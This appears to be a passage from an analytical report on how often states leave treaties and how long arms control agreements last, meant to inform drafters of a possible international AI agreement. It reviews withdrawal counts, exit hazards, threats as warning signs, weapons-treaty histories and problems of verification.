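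ForecastBench mixes geopolitics with economics and other subjects, so its overall score doesn't show how well AI predicts the fall of governments. It does suggest that, for questions about the next few months, AI can give treaty drafters forecasts about as good as a superforecaster's, in minutes and for thousands of questions. That would make it practical to monitor every signatory continuously, which no panel of human experts could do. But *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived, a fault that would make them slow to detect a crisis.

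Testing AI over longer periods is harder. ForecastBench can rank a system within weeks of its entry, but a ten-year forecast made today can't be scored until 2036, when the system will be long obsolete. Researchers can avoid the wait by asking about past events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. However, the answers to such questions can reach the system through search results or its training data.

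Leakage is certain for the 1997 questions because every current model was trained on text saying that India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know an outcome does not reproduce real ignorance. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1997. Until someone runs that test, the evidence on forecasting 25 years ahead comes mostly from the 47 people Tetlock questioned in 1988 and 1997, and none of his long-range questions were about which regimes would fall.

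## How often do states leave treaties, and has anyone predicted it?

Governments also leave treaties without collapsing, so treaty drafters need a separate base rate for exit. Researchers have counted exits several times in the past two decades, and their totals range from 387 to more than 4,800, mostly because they counted different things.

### Why the counts differ

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, searched United Nations and other treaty records and found 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties (those with more than two parties) between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. Legal scholars had mostly assumed that exit was extremely rare.

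Many of these exits were trivial. Foreign ministries sometimes go through their old treaties and leave the ones that no longer matter, which Helfer calls "housekeeping". A state also leaves some International Labour Organization (ILO) conventions automatically when it ratifies a newer version. Helfer's total includes both kinds.

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt tried to isolate the contentious cases. Schmidt counted 1,430 withdrawals in UN records for 1945 to 2010, but only 572 were cases in which one state left while the others remained bound. This definition excludes treaties that the parties ended together, as the Soviet Union and its allies ended the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Schmidt also counted 74,255 ratifications, more than twice Helfer's total, although both used UN records and Schmidt's period is only six years longer. Schmidt may have included other ways of joining a treaty, such as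 accession by a state that did not sign it originally.

In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Bang-Jensen used all publicly registered treaties to identify over 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. If these include treaties between two states, that would explain much of the difference from Helfer's count. Helfer left those treaties out and notes that exits from them are much more numerous.

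The smallest total comes from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* They counted only withdrawals from formal organizations, meaning those with at least three member states, a founding treaty and a secretariat, which leaves out the Paris climate agreement and New START. They worked mainly from news reports, so they may have missed withdrawals that the press did not cover.

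| Source | Period | What counts | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 1914–2022 | Withdrawals from 534 formal organizations | 387 |
| Schmidt | 1945–2010 | One state leaves a multilateral treaty and others stay | 572 |
| Schmidt | 1945–2010 | All withdrawals from multilateral treaties | 1,430 |
| Helfer | 1945–2004 | All withdrawals from multilateral treaties with an exit clause | 1,547 |
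| Bang-Jensen | 1919–2019 | Withdrawals from all publicly registered treaties | Over 4,800 |

Schmidt points out that UN records omit states that stop complying without giving notice, so every count here covers only lawful, public exits. For an agreement on AI, secret violations could matter more.

### An annual rate for one membership

To turn these counts into an annual hazard, we need the number of membership-years (one state belonging to one treaty for one year). The studies don't give that number, so the estimates below rest on assumptions.

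For treaties, I assume that the average ratification had been in force for 25 years by the end of each study. The average would be 30 to 33 years if states had ratified treaties at an even pace, but they ratified more in later decades. At 25 years each, Schmidt's 74,255 ratifications amount to about 1.9 million membership-years, and Helfer's 32,021 to about 800,000. Assuming 20 or 33 years instead would change the rates by about a quarter.

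Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report on Good Authority, a political science website, that states withdrew from international organizations in 2% of country-years since 1914. If the average country belonged to about 40 organizations over that period, the rate per membership is about 0.05% a year. They also report that the United States left 18 organizations from 1919 through 2025 and belongs to about 90 today. If its memberships grew steadily from near zero, it accumulated about 4,800 membership-years.

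| One membership | Annual rate | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, one state leaves and others stay (Schmidt) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Treaty, any withdrawal (Schmidt) | 0.08% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Treaty, any withdrawal (Helfer) | 0.19% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Organization, any country (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Organization, United States (Good Authority) | 0.4% | 4% | 11% |

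In Helfer's figures, exits between 2000 and 2004 came to 0.7% of all ratifications since 1945, or 0.14% a year, which is close to the 0.19% a year estimated here for the whole period.

All of these rates are far below the annual hazard of regime change, but they don't show that states would rarely leave an AI agreement, because the average treaty requires little of its members. Some treaties only commit governments to what they already do, so states have no reason to leave them. A treaty that stopped the United States and China from building their most profitable and militarily useful technology would give both a lasting reason to leave.

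The averages also hide large differences between treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties in Helfer's data concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member by 2004. The total number of exits was much larger than 191, so a few treaties must have lost many members each. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14% for those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War. Some of these had probably become obsolete, and Helfer suggests that treaties may have an average "shelf life".

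Exit rates vary widely between treaties. In 2026 the United States became the first state to announce that it would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on that decision. Nearly every state belongs, so the convention had gone more than 5,000 membership-years without an exit. Seven of the 125 members of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and genocide, had begun to leave by November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). All seven had announced their exits since the start of 2025, which is close to 3% of the members a year and about 15 times the highest treaty rate in the table.

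Security treaties appear to be more stable than most. They make up 9% of the treaties in Schmidt's data but only 4% (nine of 222) of the cases in which a treaty lost its first member. Bang-Jensen also finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labor or environmental ones. But the category ranges from alliances to rules on military bases, so treaties that limit weapons need to be counted separately.

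### What comes before an exit

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that withdrawal is usually a bargaining move. A state that dislikes an organization's policies first tries to change them through votes, funding and diplomacy. If these fail, it may threaten to leave, which makes the other members consider carrying on without it. By their count, states withdrew to negotiate change in two-thirds of cases.

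In their statistical tests, withdrawal was more likely when a government's preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when a state's power was declining. A government whose preferences have diverged has more to complain about and fewer allies for reform inside the organization. A state that expects to be weaker in ten years has its best chance of extracting concessions now.

For AI treaties, the second finding suggests watching the party that is falling behind, although that party might also gain the most from a treaty that holds its rival back. The finding may not apply to AI, because von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied organizations of every kind, most of which don't govern a race.

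Several popular explanations did worse. Populist leaders complain more about international organizations but do not leave them at a higher rate. Countries were no more likely to leave as they became more dependent on the world economy. Nationalism had no consistent effect, but other researchers find that it is an important driver, so its role is still unsettled.

Studies disagree about whether stronger institutions make exit more likely, and this is the disagreement that matters most for an AI treaty. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organization's authority and withdrawal, and no sign that tough enforcement drives members out. Bang-Jensen used machine learning to label features of a large set of treaties and found that precise obligations and delegating authority to an outside body significantly increase the likelihood of exit. Dispute-settlement provisions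 may lower it.

Both results could be right, since they cover different populations and most treaties have no organization attached. An AI agreement with inspectors and numerical limits on computing power would be precise and delegate authority, so Bang-Jensen's finding would suggest a higher risk of exit. But a vague treaty without inspectors might keep its members only because it required nothing of them.

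Bang-Jensen also separates principled exits, in which a state rejects a treaty's norms, from pragmatic ones, in which it leaves to avoid the consequences of violating the treaty. Countries with strong protections for women and workers were more likely to leave early ILO conventions that restricted women's work, because they had come to see those rules as unfair. Burundi's departure from the ICC was pragmatic. South Africa had a similar conflict with the court but decided to stay and use the treaty's dispute procedure. This distinction explains why some of the states that leave treaties most often, even relative to how many they have joined, are committed cooperators such as Canada, Sweden and Japan. A long list of exits is therefore weak evidence that a state is an unreliable partner.

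Exits also cluster in time. Bang-Jensen finds peaks during decolonization and at the end of the Cold War. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find them in 1935–1940, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the ILO, and in 1949–1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several global organizations. The conditions that would strain an AI treaty between great powers have produced waves of exit before, so drafters should expect the risk of exit to be highest when the treaty is most needed.

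It is harder to tell whether one exit causes another. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries, including France and Belgium, had left by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that most exits are isolated but departures by powerful states make others more likely. Several members may also leave over a shared grievance. After the International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to ban commercial whaling, some whaling countries left because of the ban, not because others had left first.

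### Most threats are empty, and half of leavers return

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, and he dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. Helfer reports that the United States once filed formal notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, then withdrew the notice after getting the changes it wanted.

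Threats to leave are the best available warning of a treaty exit, even if only 10% of them lead to one. Schmidt writes that states usually signal an exit through posturing, negotiations or threats. Suppose that nine in ten exits follow a threat, that one threat in ten leads to an exit, and that the overall exit rate is 0.1% a year. Out of 100,000 memberships, 100 would then end in a year, 90 of them after a threat.

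| | State leaves | State stays | Share leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| No threat | 10 | 99,090 | 0.01% |

Under these assumptions, a state that has threatened to leave is about 1,000 times as likely to do so as one that hasn't. The true ratio could be several times larger or smaller, since nobody has measured how many exits come without warning, and the 10% figure has no time limit. Still, a threat would be a far better predictor of exit than any country characteristic that scholars have tested, even though most threats, like most of the Goldstone model's flags, are false alarms.

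About half of the states that withdraw from an organization later rejoin it. The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on December 31, 2026. Helfer describes how several communist states walked out of UN agencies in the 1950s and came back within a few years. They accepted the agencies' description of their absence as a pause in participation, and states in this position often paid part of the dues they had missed.

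The prospect that a state will return is much less reassuring for an AI agreement. UNESCO could resume its work with the United States after a gap of five or twenty years. But a state with a breakout time of a few months could leave an AI treaty and finish what the treaty forbids long before it had any reason to return.

Leaving a treaty does have diplomatic consequences, though they seem modest. Schmidt compared how often other states joined treaties the leaver already belonged to, before and after its exit. In the seven years after the exit, fellow members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties than similar non-members. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that is about 29 fewer ratifications out of 368. The effect was larger when the leaver was a major power, but a government that believed advanced AI would decide its security would probably accept this loss of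 cooperation.

### How often organizations end

An agreement can also end for everyone at once. Of 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. Some expired or dissolved formally, others collapsed in wars, and a few lapsed for lack of money or interest. Those that ended had lasted 23 years on average.

About 8% of all the organizations ended within ten years of their founding and about 20% within twenty, or roughly 1% a year. At that rate, 26% would be gone after 30 years. In a given year, an organization is therefore much more likely to end than to lose any particular member. Part of the reason is that states often replace a technical organization with a new one that does the same job. Security organizations end at above-average rates, usually during geopolitical upheaval, and states tend not to replace them. Organizations with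 large and varied memberships tend to last longer, which is a disadvantage for an AI agreement among only a few powers.

*The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major international organizations that have died since 1815, and finds that states dissolve major organizations at considerably lower rates than minor ones.

International organizations rarely die because a member leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, finds that one in six withdrawals precedes the organization's death. But if 1% of organizations die each year, one in six will be gone within 18 years whether or not anyone leaves. The paper does find that organizations die sooner when founding members leave, and the great powers would almost certainly be founding members of an AI treaty.

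### The United States in 2026

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The list looks like a strong counterexample to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's claim that withdrawal is not increasing, either in absolute numbers over the past 10 to 15 years or relative to the growing number of organizations.

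The US order is weaker than it looks. Only six of the 66 bodies are formal organizations by their definition, and many of the others are forums, funds or programs. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits, and some, such as the UN University, have no member states. IDDRI, a French policy institute, calculates that the withdrawals announced from January 2025 to January 2026 account for only 4% of what the United States gave to international organizations in 2023. The United States is staying in the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

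Even so, six withdrawals would be a sharp break for the United States, which had never left more than two organizations in one year. The order also had legal effects. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records the United States' February 27 notice that it would leave the climate convention, effective a year later. In September the United States left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

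In July the US government launched a diplomatic push to "dismantle" the ICC, and by late November Chad, Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan had begun to withdraw from it. The Express Tribune notes that the court had criticized Tajikistan in March for failing to arrest Vladimir Putin, so the American campaign may not have been Tajikistan's only reason. These four notices and the six American ones make ten in 2026, almost three times the long-run average of 3.6 withdrawals a year, though some may never take effect. The claim that withdrawal has not risen holds for the century that ended in 2022, but 2026 looks like the start of another cluster.

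How often the United States leaves also depends on the definition. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 occasions since 1945, about two a year, on which the country ended its support for an international agreement or organization. Some came in earlier decades, and some under leaders who favored working with other countries, so drafters probably can't count on American exits stopping when a particular president leaves office.

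### Forecasts of exit and of nuclear spread

Hardly anyone has forecast treaty exit in a form that can be scored, and the record consists mostly of a few famous predictions. Tetlock's long-range study included no questions on treaties. Forecasting platforms have listed individual questions, such as whether the United States will leave NATO, but there seems to be no published collection of resolved exit questions large enough to test forecasters' calibration.

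In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy told a press conference he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless his government succeeded in its efforts to prevent it. By 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. Like Tetlock's nuclear experts, Kennedy expected more new nuclear states than appeared.

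But his warning was conditional, so we can't simply count it as wrong. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban that August, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968. These treaties may be partly why the spread was slower than he feared.

In 2012 many investors expected Greece to abandon the euro. In February, Willem Buiter and Ebrahim Rahbari, the Citigroup economists who coined the word "Grexit", put the chance at 50% within 18 months. In July they raised it to 90% within 12 to 18 months. Greece kept the euro, so their July forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is perfect. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 0%, the historical rate because no member had ever left the euro, would have scored 0.

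The economists knew far more about Greek debt than a base rate reflects, but that knowledge made their forecast worse. They seem to have underestimated how hard other governments would work to prevent an exit. In the same week as the 90% forecast, the president of the European Central Bank promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. The EU's treaties also contain no procedure for leaving the euro while staying in the EU, so a forecaster would have had to specify what counted as leaving.

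Forecasters made the opposite mistake with Brexit. On June 23, 2016, the day Britain voted on leaving the European Union, betting odds implied a roughly 10% to 25% chance that Leave would win. About 52% of voters chose to leave. Schmidt treats the result as an exception to the rule that exits rarely come as a surprise.

The vote was less of a surprise than people remember. Even a 10% chance of a vote to leave is about 200 times the annual rate at which countries leave organizations, and the government had announced the vote well in advance. The odds also covered only the vote, while a treaty partner would want to know whether and when Britain would leave. Britain was originally due to leave on March 29, 2019, but did not leave until January 31, 2020, so someone who correctly predicted the vote could still have lost a bet on the exit date.

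Some exits were expected. In 1965, Schmidt recounts, NATO officials began preparing for France to withdraw from the alliance's agreement on the status of its forces, and France announced its withdrawal in March 1966. When the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Australia's prime minister remarked that Trump had long promised to do so. The US withdrawals of January 2026 also came with warning, because eleven months earlier Trump had ordered a review of every international organization and treaty to which the country belonged.

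These successful forecasts required little skill because leaders had said what they intended to do. They also gave treaty partners months of warning rather than decades. Hindsight makes it easy to pick out the threats that led to exits. In 2018 Trump also threatened to leave NATO, and a forecaster who took every such statement at face value would have wrongly predicted that the United States would leave both NATO and the postal union.

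Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use statistical methods to identify conditions that make exit more likely on average, but they do not report in their summaries how well those conditions would have predicted future exits. Researchers could test this as Goldstone and colleagues did for political instability, by estimating a model on withdrawals up to 2000 and ranking every membership by risk for the years that followed. However, states make fewer than four withdrawals from organizations a year, so even a decade of forecasts would cover only about 35, and very few of those would involve a great power leaving a treaty that constrained it.

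## How durable are agreements that limit weapons?

General exit rates are weak evidence about states that are strongly tempted to leave. Agreements that limit weapons are a closer precedent for limits on AI, because each party gives up a military advantage that a rival might seize. Finke points out that the ABM Treaty restricted future missile defenses as well as existing ones. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the size and guns of future warships. A limit on training compute would likewise restrict future AI systems.

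The comparison is imperfect, because missiles earn their owners no money, while advanced AI could be very profitable.

### Twelve treaties

The first five treaties in the table had between two and five parties, and the other seven have many.

| Treaty | What it covers | In force | Duration and notice period | Who left, and the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Large warships | 1923–1936 | Until at least the end of 1936; 2 years | Japan, which wanted the same limits as Britain and the United States |
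| ABM Treaty | Defenses against long-range missiles | 1972–2002 | Unlimited; 6 months | United States, to defend against terrorists and "rogue" states |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1988–2019 | Unlimited; 6 months | United States, which accused Russia of cheating |
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 | 15 years, extendable; 6 months | Nobody; it expired |
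| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | 10 years, extendable by 5; 3 months | Nobody; Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired |
| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) | Tanks, artillery and aircraft | Since 1992 | Unlimited; 150 days | Russia in 2023, citing NATO's expansion |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | Since 2002 | Unlimited; 6 months | United States in 2020, citing Russian limits on flights; Russia in 2021, citing the US exit |
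| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons | Since 1970 | 25 years, made unlimited in 1995; 3 months | North Korea in 2003 (disputed), citing US hostility |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | Since 1975 | Unlimited; 3 months | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons | Since 1997 | Unlimited; 90 days | Nobody |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Anti-personnel landmines | Since 1999 | Unlimited; 6 months | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 2025, Finland and Poland in 2026, citing the threat from Russia |
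| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Cluster bombs and shells | Since 2010 | Unlimited; 6 months | Lithuania in 2025, citing the threat from Russia |

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, although Finke gives the period as six months. Even six months is fairly short. Finke reports that a four-month notice period would rank at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements of all kinds. States apparently don't want to stay bound for long once they feel endangered.

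A long notice period also gives a departing country time to prepare. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty in 1936. Its navy had already begun designing the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, and construction began in 1937.

### How long they lasted

All five agreements among a few powers have ended. They lasted 13, 15, 15, 30 and 31 years, an average of 21. The three with fixed terms lasted their full terms, and the United States withdrew from the two with no end date after about three decades.

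The seven larger treaties all remain in force, and their median age is 30 years. The CFE is in force only formally, because the NATO members suspended it after Russia left.

The table below turns these records into annual rates per membership, using estimates of how many states belonged to the larger treaties over time.

| One membership | Exits | Membership-years | Annual rate | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
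|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven larger treaties | 10 | about 28,000 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1% |
| The same seven, since November 2020 | 9 | about 5,500 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Four treaties between Washington and Moscow | 2 | 182 | 1.1% | 10% | 28% |
| United States and Russia in all twelve | 5 | 575 | 0.9% | 8% | 23% |

States leave the larger weapons treaties about as rarely as they leave treaties in general (0.03% to 0.19% a year, by the estimates in the previous section). The rate for the four treaties between Washington and Moscow is 6 to 40 times as high as those estimates, but it is based on only two exits, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 4% a year. The rates also depend on which treaties are included. Adding the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which no state has left, would lower the rates in the first and last rows.

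Nine of the ten exits from the larger treaties have happened since November 2020. A forecaster who looked at the record in 2019 would have found one disputed exit in about 23,000 membership-years and could easily have concluded that such treaties hardly ever lose members. Bowlsby and colleagues found the same problem in models of political instability.

Past agreements also provide little evidence of how long China would accept a cap on a technology it considers vital. It has stayed in the NPT and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, but the NPT lets it keep its nuclear arsenal. According to the NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, China has never joined an agreement that limits strategic nuclear arms, the long-range weapons that can reach a rival's homeland.

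### A new weapon or a new threat

In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, saying that it "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people". The Soviet Union, the other original party, no longer existed, and Bush was worried about states that had never signed.

Russia called the decision a mistake but reacted mildly at first. It abandoned START II, which had never taken effect, but the two governments also signed a new agreement to cut their deployed warheads. The larger consequences came later. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled several weapons designed to get past missile defenses and presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

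The European exits from the Mine Ban Treaty also began with a state outside the agreement. Russia never joined, and its neighbors reconsidered their own membership after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). They wrote that their security situation "has fundamentally deteriorated" since their countries joined (Semafor, *Poland and Baltic nations to quit landmine treaty over Russia threat*, 2025).

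The three Baltic states had belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty for 20 to 22 years when they withdrew. Theirs were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to *Statement by the 22MSP President* (Ichikawa, 2025), by the diplomat who then presided over its meetings. With Finland and Poland, they became the largest group of states ever to leave a humanitarian disarmament treaty, as *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes.

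None of these governments had collapsed or changed its constitution. They left because their estimate of the danger had changed, and they announced their plans to leave at least nine months before the exits took effect. But the threat alone did not determine whether a country left. Warner (2025) points out in *Disarming Disarmament* that Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed.

Iran may be the next test of the NPT. Iranian state media reported that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, after the American and Israeli strikes of 2026 (PressTV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). In November the head of the parliament's national security committee said parliament could pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave (*Fars*, 2026, in the Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta).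 States carry out only about one in ten threats to leave international organizations, and a single threat is hard to interpret. North Korea, for example, gave notice in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and announced its exit again ten years later.

### Alleged cheating

The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. Inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the commission that handled disputes could not settle this one. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left that August.

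Russia's alleged cheating may not have been enough to make the United States leave, since it stayed in the treaty for five years after making the accusation. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had built hundreds of missiles of a kind the treaty denied the United States. If China's missiles were the main reason, perfect Russian compliance might only have delayed the exit.

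The United States left the treaty and, 16 days later, tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia declared a moratorium on deploying such missiles but dropped it in August 2025, citing American deployment plans (Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Russia has since fired intermediate-range missiles at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026, and is building a base for them in Belarus, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

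### Suspension

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, which the treaty does not provide for. He made any return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine, and he wanted future talks to cover the British and French arsenals. Russia stopped sharing data on its forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States responded by withholding its own data.

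Russia promised to respect the numerical limits anyway, and it seems to have done so, or to have come close. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits, but thought Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. American officials relied on satellites and other intelligence for this judgment, because inspectors had not visited since the pandemic began in March 2020.

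Neither party withdrew from New START, so a forecaster who predicted this in 2011 would have been right. But the parties inspected each other's bases for only nine of the treaty's 15 years. An AI agreement could similarly fail while every signatory is still formally a member.

Ukraine has tried suspension for a different reason. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends, so Ukraine, which was fighting Russia, declared the treaty suspended instead. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

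Russia suspended its participation in the CFE treaty in 2007 and formally left 16 years later. Someone who took the suspension as a warning of withdrawal would have been right, but it gave no useful indication of when Russia would leave.

### Expiry without a successor

New START allowed only one extension, so its final expiry date, February 5, 2026, was known in advance. The treaty had nearly lapsed five years earlier, before Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend it two weeks after Biden took office.

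In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's limits for another year if the United States did too. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but in January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." According to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026), the United States never formally answered. Its officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, and China refused to take part.

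There was an earlier period without a treaty cap on the two countries' strategic weapons, although the Federation of American Scientists calls the current one the first since 1972. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles expired in 1977, and its intended replacement, SALT II, never took effect. Both governments said they would stay within the limits, and they largely did until the United States deliberately exceeded them in November 1986, citing Soviet violations. This informal restraint lasted about nine years, until neither side trusted the other to comply.

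Something similar may be happening now. On February 11, 2026, Russia's foreign minister said his country would keep to New START's limits for as long as the United States did. The restraint may not last, because both sides hold warheads in reserve that they could put on existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how long this would take:

| US step | Possible extra warheads | Time needed |
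|---|---|---|
| Load bombers with stored weapons | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases |
| Add warheads to submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically | Many months |
| Add warheads to land-based missiles and refill empty silos | Up to 400 | Several years for the silos |

Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If Russia and the United States both used all their spare capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks this very unlikely. The shortest breakout time is much shorter than New START's three-month notice period, so a party that prepared in advance could have gained hundreds of deployed weapons before its withdrawal took legal effect.

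In June 2026 SIPRI expected both countries to increase their deployments in the coming years. In August the Pentagon was planning to rely more on shorter-range nuclear weapons, which might weaken the case for a larger strategic arsenal (Arms Control Association, *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance*, 2026). By late September talks on a successor had not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

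On November 19 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They named no steps toward limiting their arsenals (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)) and set no timetable (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). More encouragingly, Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates.

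Much of the damage to arms control came from disputes over other issues. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine, and China broke off nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept arms control separate from their other disputes, but the Federation of American Scientists doubts that this is still possible. Anyone forecasting how long an AI agreement will last would therefore also have to forecast relations over Taiwan.

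### Secret violation

No state has ever left the Biological Weapons Convention, so by exit rate it is one of the two most durable treaties in the first table. But the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, began violating it almost immediately.

Soviet leaders approved a large new biological weapons program in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that also did civilian medical work. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible.

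The convention has no inspection system that could have settled the question. Western governments got firm evidence only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The US government still accuses Russia of violating the convention.

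Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was also running a secret biological weapons program until he visited its former facilities in 1991. The United States had ended its program in 1969. A treaty without inspections can fail even when one side complies, because the other side may not believe that it is complying.

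The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections under the NPT, and its board has found six members in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Only North Korea later announced that it was leaving the treaty, so a forecaster who counted only exits would have missed the other five breaches.

The Soviet program ran for 16 years before Pasechnik defected, and inspectors of an AI agreement would have far less time. Suppose a state needed 12 months to build a forbidden AI system in secret, and inspectors had the same chance of finding the project each month. They would need a monthly chance of about 17.5% to have a 90% chance of finding it before completion, because the chance of missing it in all 12 months would then be 0.825^12, or about 10%.

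### Does arms control work?

The record of exits does not show whether the treaties changed what states did. A state that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining the NPT, so the treaty could have many members that comply and still have no effect. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to separate the treaty's effect from states' prior inclination to join, using data on about 160 countries from 1970 to 2000. After adjusting for that inclination, they still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

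Their result supports the treaty, but a statistical adjustment can account only for motives the researchers can measure. The result also provides little evidence about the great powers, since the five that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 joined with the right to keep them.

States could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom make such agreements. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to a problem with monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the two sides arm instead.

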